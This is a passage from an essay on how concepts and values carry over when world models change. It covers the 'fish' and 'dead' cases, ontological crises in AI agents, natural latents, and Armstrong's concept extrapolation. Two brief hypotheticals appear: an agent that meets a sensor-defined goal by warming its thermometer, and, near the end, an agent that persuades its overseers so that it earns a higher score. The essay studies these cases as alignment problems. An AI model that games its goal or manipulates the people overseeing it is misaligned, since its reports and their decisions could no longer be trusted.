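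LaPorte's critics can fairly reply that biologists had reasons for their choice. Mammals share ancestors, warm blood and milk, so a category that puts whales with fish is worse for nearly everything zoologists want to explain. But we can accept that zoologists discovered this group rather than invented it and still ask how the word "fish" came to exclude whales. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a merchant owed inspection fees on whale oil under a law about fish oil. A well-known naturalist testified that whales were not fish. The jury decided that they were fish for the purposes of the law, without having to deny anything he had said about whales.

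The reviewer agrees with LaPorte that such decisions follow no consistent policy. Experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but nobody persuaded jewellers to stop using the word "jade" for two minerals. But the reviewer doubts that words generally become more precise over time, or that they should. Most people would seem to gain little from calling birds dinosaurs, since few people sort animals to keep up with research on ancestry.

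LaPorte's thesis fits death better than it fits gold. Before ventilators, the way people used the word "dead" could not have shown whether it meant the loss of brain function or the loss of circulation, and the Harvard committee chose between them. But research still mattered, because a decision about what a word covers can rest on a factual mistake. The American act of 1981 was based on the belief that a body could not survive for long without a working brain. When doctors learned that it could, defenders of the act had to find another argument.

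### When a decision is a new choice of values

Some decisions about how to apply an old word mostly continue its past use, while others commit people to something new. Past use constrains a decision most when some of the properties have already occurred without the others, at least occasionally. Allcard's case gave later judges a reason to examine how a person came to approve of something. People revived after drowning gave doctors a reason to require that a loss of function be irreversible. But no earlier case showed whether to call a body with a heartbeat and no brain function dead.

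Past use also constrains a decision when the concept's purposes all support the same answer. In the electricity case, the owner's loss, the thief's gain and the need for deterrence all supported calling it theft. Yet the German judges had a serious reason to refuse, because they thought people should not be punished for something the law had not clearly forbidden. They gave this principle more weight than the Dutch judges did, and were not confused about electricity or theft.

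The purposes of calling someone dead also used to coincide. When someone died, doctors stopped treatment, families began to mourn, heirs inherited and the undertaker came. These purposes can conflict when a ventilated patient has no brain function, because further treatment may be pointless while the body is still too warm and active for many families to mourn. Taking organs was not one of the old purposes. When people change the definition of death partly because organs are needed, they are making a new choice about how to treat some patients for the benefit of others. It may be a good choice, and thousands of people are alive because of it, but the earlier meaning of "dead" cannot justify it.

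It often helps to describe the decision without using the disputed word. If two jewellers agree about a stone's structure and origin, and about what to print on its label, they have little left to argue about. Two doctors may agree that a patient will never be conscious or breathe unaided, that her heart is beating and that her hypothalamus is releasing hormones. They can still disagree about whether a surgeon may take her heart. The rule against taking vital organs from the living doesn't settle this, because when people came to accept that killing was wrong, anyone with a beating heart either had a working brain or would be dead within minutes.

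## Carrying a value into a new world model

Ventilators separated properties that had always gone together, but doctors could still describe the new patients in familiar terms, as having a heartbeat and no brain function. Sometimes people learn that the terms themselves were wrong. A woman who has tried all her life to do what God wants may stop believing in God. Some of what she valued, such as looking after her neighbours, may still make sense to her, while fasting in Lent may have lost its point. AI Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith as its human example of an ontological crisis. An agent has such a crisis when it states its goals in terms of things that its improved world model no longer contains. ("Ontology" is another word for a world model in this literature.)

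The same thing could happen to an artificial agent. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. Its programmers then give it a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The new model may not include atoms at all. The agent's utility function, which scores each state of the world by how desirable it is, would then have nothing to apply to.

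Defining the goal by the agent's own sensory input would avoid the crisis, because that input will still exist whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent usually want it to change something in the world. An agent whose goal was only a high thermometer reading could achieve it by warming the thermometer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests a better solution. People don't define most of their values at the lowest level of their world model, so they can keep those values when that level changes. For example, people still wanted warm houses after physicists revised their theory of the atom. But a high-level concept can also split. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong points out that the old idea of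 temperature split into a quantity in physics and how warm or cold things feel. On a winter morning, a metal bench and a wooden one have the same physical temperature, but the metal feels colder. Anyone who had valued "warmth" would have to decide which of the two they cared about.

### Matching states by what they predict

De Blanc made the first formal attempt to translate a goal from one world model to another. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes probabilistically, and the resulting state produces a sensor reading. He looks for two translations between the models. One, *f*, turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and the other, *g*, goes in the opposite direction. The value of a state in the new model is then the average value of the old states it might correspond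 to.

A good pair of translations lets each model simulate the other. To test this for one action, we:

1. start with a state of the new model and translate it into the old one,
2. use the old model to predict what the action will do,
3. translate the prediction back into the new model, and
4. compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

The same test also runs in reverse, and the two models should agree about what the sensors will show. Let *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ be the tables that give the results of action *x* in the old and new models, and let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be the tables of sensor readings. *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly *Q* approximates *P*. In essence, de Blanc's method chooses *f* and *g* to make the following sum as small as possible:

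Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *g T*₀ˣ *f*) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *f T*₁ˣ *g*)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀ *f*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ *g*).

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right end. Then it discovers there are five. In the best result from ten runs of a simple search program, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right end. The cells next to the ends also matched. The new middle cell corresponded to the second old cell with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496.

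The middle cell would have mattered to this agent if its goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left. In the old corridor that was also the cell next to the right end, so there was no way to tell which description expressed the goal. In the new corridor the two descriptions pick out different cells. De Blanc's translation would give full value to the cell next to the right end and about half value to the third from the left. It calculates these values from the corridor's layout. If the designers had wanted the agent in the third cell because it had a power socket, they would need to find out which cell of the new corridor has the socket.

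De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. The search found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, so an agent might reach a different translation from a different starting point. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and movements, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even a perfect version would match states by what they lead the agent to observe, regardless of why anyone had valued them.

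### Variables that carry over between models

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that a concept of its own will have a counterpart in another agent's model, whatever that model looks like inside. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions with respect to some set of observable things:

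- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent variable, the observable things tell us nothing more about one another.
- **Redundancy.** Each observable thing is enough by itself to determine the latent variable.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Anyone who measures one small region of the gas can work out the temperature of the whole. Once they know the temperature, they can infer almost nothing more about the molecules in a distant region from the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in the one they measured.

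The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation for those two parts. Alice can guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because each part alone then determines Alice's variable, so the two parts share the information in it. Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so it must contain this information too. Naturalness is necessary because Bob could use either part itself as his latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. Bob's variable is therefore guaranteed to determine Alice's only if each part alone determines hers.

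Alice and Bob could also be the same scientist before and after a change of theory. If the old theory's predictions about two parts of the world were correct, and the new theory explains the connection between those parts, then any natural latent variable of the old theory has a counterpart in the new one, even if the two theories differ in every other way.

Exact natural latents are rare because they require something about one part to be perfectly predictable from the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version that allows for errors, in which some uncertainty about Alice's variable may remain once we know Bob's. For two parts, this uncertainty is at most the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains given the first part alone, plus the uncertainty that remains given the second part alone, plus any connection between the parts that Bob's variable doesn't explain.

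### One mechanism or two

The earlier invented example, in which one mechanism makes each of five properties likely, shows how this applies to a property cluster. The mechanism satisfies mediation exactly, since the properties are independent of one another once we know whether it is present. It satisfies redundancy only approximately. Before we examine a thing, our uncertainty about whether it has the mechanism is one bit.

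| Properties checked | Chance of a wrong guess about the mechanism | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 10% | 0.26 bits |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.14 bits |
| 4 | 2.8% | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.04 bits |

(A fourth property does not reduce the chance of a wrong guess because it allows ties, though it does make some guesses more certain.)

Four of the five properties identify the mechanism fairly well, but the theorem requires stronger redundancy than that. If the two parts of the world are single properties, the theorem allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, which is hardly a guarantee. If they are a group of three properties and a group of two, the limit is about 0.40 bits. If a kind had ten such properties, each group of five would identify the mechanism, and the limit would fall to about 0.09 bits. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*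 illustrates the general point with a biased die. One roll gives little information about the bias, but 500 rolls give a lot, so we can split 1,000 rolls into two halves that each reveal it. Two or three such groups are enough to show that two agents' variables match.

We can treat a whole kind in the same way. One atom of gold is enough to find gold's atomic number, but a vet needs a large sample of cats to estimate how often cats have kidney disease. Two large samples will give nearly the same answer, so two observers who have never met could both learn the typical properties of cats, even though no single cat has all of them.

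People often want to replace a hidden mechanism with something they can observe. In the ten-property example, they could check whether most of the properties in either group are present, and the two groups would give the same answer about 98 per cent of the time. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* concerns whether such a summary always exists when an approximate natural latent does. Wentworth and Lorell's first proof contained a mistake, but Lorell published a computer-checked proof in August 2026. It shows that, for two observable things, the summary's error is at most a fixed multiple of the latent's error. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and others soon reduced it to 96. That is still too large for the result to be informative about the ten properties, though numerical tests suggest that the true multiple is about 2.

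In the earlier variant with two mechanisms, M1 sustains the first three properties and M2 the other two. As long as M1 and M2 nearly always occur together, an agent can treat them as one. If each is present in half of things, and 99 per cent of things have both or neither, then knowing whether a thing has M1 leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it has M2. "Has M1", "has M2", "has both" and "has at least one" are nearly the same variable, and a translation that confused them would rarely cause a mistake.

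If the agent then moves to a place where M1 and M2 occur independently, the first three properties provide no information about M2, and the last two provide none about M1. A second agent who studied the same place carefully would also need to distinguish two mechanisms, so the agents could still understand each other. But the four descriptions of the old concept differed in the old place only by an error small enough to ignore, and the theorem does not determine which of them the concept should now follow.

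### Would another mind find our values?

AI alignment researchers have debated on online forums whether human values, like trees, are a pattern that other minds would also find. In one exchange, an optimist argued that an isolated group of people living among trees would still have a word for them. Wentworth and Lorell make a related argument that babies, who can learn a word from a handful of examples, could hardly do so unless they had already worked out most of what the word might refer to.

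A sceptic in the exchange asked whether an acorn, a seedling in a plastic bag or a log without its bark counts as a tree. Cultures probably differ about such cases, and one person may answer differently on different occasions. The optimist replied that a cluster can be precise without a sharp boundary. For example, a group of measurements might have an average of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08, even though some points near its edge could be counted in or out. Boyd could have made the same reply about species.

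The sceptic had a stronger argument about how anyone would find the right pattern. Many patterns fit what people say and do, and we need some standard for choosing between them. We can check whether what we learn from logs is also true of standing trees. A method for learning human values is much harder to check, because we can't judge whether it works well without already having some idea of what people value. For example, a method that predicted every choice a gambler made would not show which of those choices were mistakes.

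The optimist answered that we want the pattern that people's ideas of their own values move towards as they learn more. This resembles Väyrynen's defence of Boyd, and it works if people would reach the same ideas whatever order they learned things in. But if people first met beings with only one of M1 and M2, they might come to value whichever one those beings had.

Another objection is that value concepts depend on the minds that use them. An artificial mind would probably have something like our concept of an electron, but if it never experienced effort, it might not have our concept of a task being easy. Optimists reply that any mind that wants to predict people has to represent what they value, even if it finds their values strange. That is true, but a mind can represent a value without adopting it, just as a historian can learn what the Aztecs considered a proper sacrifice without wanting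 to perform one.

Some values are also more likely than others to be patterns in the world. An alien scientist who studied people carefully might well form a concept close to well-being, but probably not one close to excellence, which Adams thought too diverse to form a cluster.

### Keeping several candidates

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. It does not assume that an old concept has one correct successor. Armstrong, a co-author, told the AXRP podcast that the changes that require concept extrapolation form a continuum, from painting a car a new colour, which obviously leaves it a car, to changing a world model so much that it is unclear what to do.

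Armstrong recommends that an AI system generate several candidate extensions when features that used to occur together no longer do. In one of his examples, researchers train a system on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Either the expression or the word would explain the training labels. If the system then sees an unsmiling person with "happy" written on the picture, it should consider both explanations rather than silently pick one.

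Listing every candidate in advance would be impractical. Armstrong describes a task in which a system sees pictures of either two handwritten zeros, one above the other, or two handwritten ones arranged the same way. People see two features in each picture, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve in either digit could also be used to classify the picture. If the system later sees a zero above a one, the important distinction is between top and bottom. If it sees pictures that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, a different distinction matters. So new observations show which features can occur separately, although people still have to say which of them they care about. Likewise, nobody had a reason to distinguish M1 from M2 until a being was found with only one of them.

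The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder case. A man has always wanted a high bank balance. This fits both the hypothesis that he always will and the hypothesis that he will want a low one once the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. Armstrong thinks a system should ignore such reversals unless something in the man's behaviour or opinions is evidence of one. That seems a sensible way to exclude absurd candidates, but it does not help with M1 and M2, because neither caring only about M1 nor caring about both is absurd.

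Armstrong thinks that some extensions of a value are better than others, though he does not believe in a "true essence of human value" that a good method would be bound to find. The men who declared in 1776 that all men are created equal did not intend to give women the vote, but Armstrong sees a fairly straight line from their words to the suffragettes. Supporters of women's suffrage could argue that the reasons for giving men political rights applied equally to women. Anyone who accepted those reasons was under some pressure to accept the extension, so it was not just an arbitrary choice.

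### A choice between two futures

Suppose that M1 gives a being pleasures and pains, and that M2 gives it plans and attachments that it cares about. Every being that people had met had both or neither, and people valued the ones with both. An agent working for these people wants to bring about as many of the beings they value as possible. It now has to choose between option X, which would bring about 100 beings with M1 only, and option Y, which would bring about 60 beings with both.

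X is better by 100 to 60 if M1 is enough, and Y is better by 60 to 0 if a being needs both mechanisms. More generally, if a being with both counts for 1 and a being with M1 alone counts for *w*, then X is worth 100*w* and Y is worth 60, so X is better when *w* is greater than 0.6.

The agent can't find *w* by studying people's past choices. Suppose it begins by giving the hypothesis that M1 is enough a probability of *p*. Because M1 and M2 always occurred together, each past choice was exactly as likely on this hypothesis as on the hypothesis that both are needed. If *L* is the probability of all the past choices on either hypothesis, then by Bayes' theorem the new probability is

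*pL* ÷ (*pL* + (1 − *p*)*L*) = *p*.

A million recorded choices would leave the agent where it started.

The agent could use a formula instead, but different formulas give different answers. M1 sustains three of the five properties, so if *w* were the share of properties present, it would be 0.6 and the options would tie. If the agent still used its old model, with one mechanism and the earlier probabilities, it would assign a probability of 0.9 to the mechanism being present in a being with three properties. Using that probability as *w*, X would win by 90 to 60. But if M1 had sustained two properties and M2 three, the probability would have been 0.1, and Y would have won by 60 to 10. The number of observable properties a mechanism sustains is a poor reason for valuing the beings that have it.

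Armstrong suggests that an agent could be conservative and look for an outcome that does reasonably well on every candidate. For example, it could add the logarithms of the scores, which ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the scores. Y scores 60 on both candidates, for a product of 3,600, while X scores 100 and 0, for a product of 0. Splitting the resources equally would give 50 beings with M1 only and 30 with both, so the scores would be 80 and 30 and the product 2,400. The agent would therefore put everything into Y.

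This rule favours beings with both mechanisms, because they count under either candidate. Even if X offered 1,000 beings, the agent would put about 53 per cent of its resources into Y, and this share would never fall below half, however large that number became. People who were nearly sure that M1 is enough would consider that a terrible waste. Armstrong calls conservative combination a placeholder, not a full method, and accepts that it fails when candidates are directly opposed, as when one places value on suffering and another on preventing it.

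### Probability or judgement

A weight of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5 that M1 is enough both make X worth 50 and Y worth 60. But if 0.5 is a probability, the agent could benefit from finding out whether M1 is enough before it chooses. It would then choose X if M1 is enough and Y if both mechanisms are needed, so its expected value would be ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80. That is 20 more than choosing Y now, so the answer is worth as much as 20 additional beings with both mechanisms. If 0.5 is a weight that people have settled on, the agent has no reason to delay because there is nothing to find out.

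Part of *w* may well be a matter of fact. Past choices do not distinguish M1 from M2, but the reasons behind those choices might. If people helped these beings because they could not bear their cries, and never thought about the beings' plans, this would suggest that M1 moved them. Psychologists could investigate this, and the agent could ask people directly. But a woman who learned this about herself might conclude that she had been overlooking something important, because she now saw how much the beings' plans mattered to them. Her past motives would be evidence of what she used to care about, but she would still have to decide what to care about now.

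Some moral realists would say that there is a fact about how much beings with M1 alone matter, regardless of what anyone has cared about so far. They can treat *w* as uncertain in the ordinary sense, but they still need to explain what would count as evidence about it, since neither past choices nor the facts about M1 and M2 settle it. On Boyd's account, the matter may be indeterminate, in which case choosing a number for *w* would be a new value judgement, however precisely an agent calculated with it.

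Armstrong wants an agent to extend its values in a way that "could be Bayesian in retrospect", because agents whose goals change in other ways tend to behave badly. We should later be able to describe the agent as having learned about one fixed set of values, even if nobody could have written them down at the start. He also says that human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards people's real values. But if people have not yet decided how much M1 alone should count, they have no real values on this point for the feedback to match.

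This creates a practical danger if the agent will score its results by whatever weight people finally adopt. At present it can be sure of only 60. If it persuades people that M1 is enough, it can choose X and score 100, so it has a reason to persuade them whether or not its arguments are good. If *w* were a fact, persuading people would change their opinions but not the score. An agent that waits for a human decision must therefore not gain more from one decision than from another. Its designers would also have to say what counts as improper persuasion, which is itself a value concept with unclear cases.

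Designers can also make the decision without noticing. De Blanc suggested that programmers might state a goal in one model and have a rule translate it into all the others before anyone turns the agent on. By writing that rule, the programmers would have fixed *w* for beings nobody had yet imagined. They may have chosen the rule because it was easy to compute, and they have no special authority on the value of a being that can suffer but cannot plan.

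The agent might understand M1 and M2 better than any person does, and people should want to hear what it knows. It should tell them that one option leads to 100 beings that can feel but cannot plan, and the other to 60 that can do both. If it reported only that X produced more of "the beings you value", it would already have decided for them. The decision seems to belong to the people whose value it is and to those who will live with the result. That includes the beings themselves, but the ones with M1 alone could not argue their own case, so somebody would have to speak for them, and that person would need a view about how much they matter.
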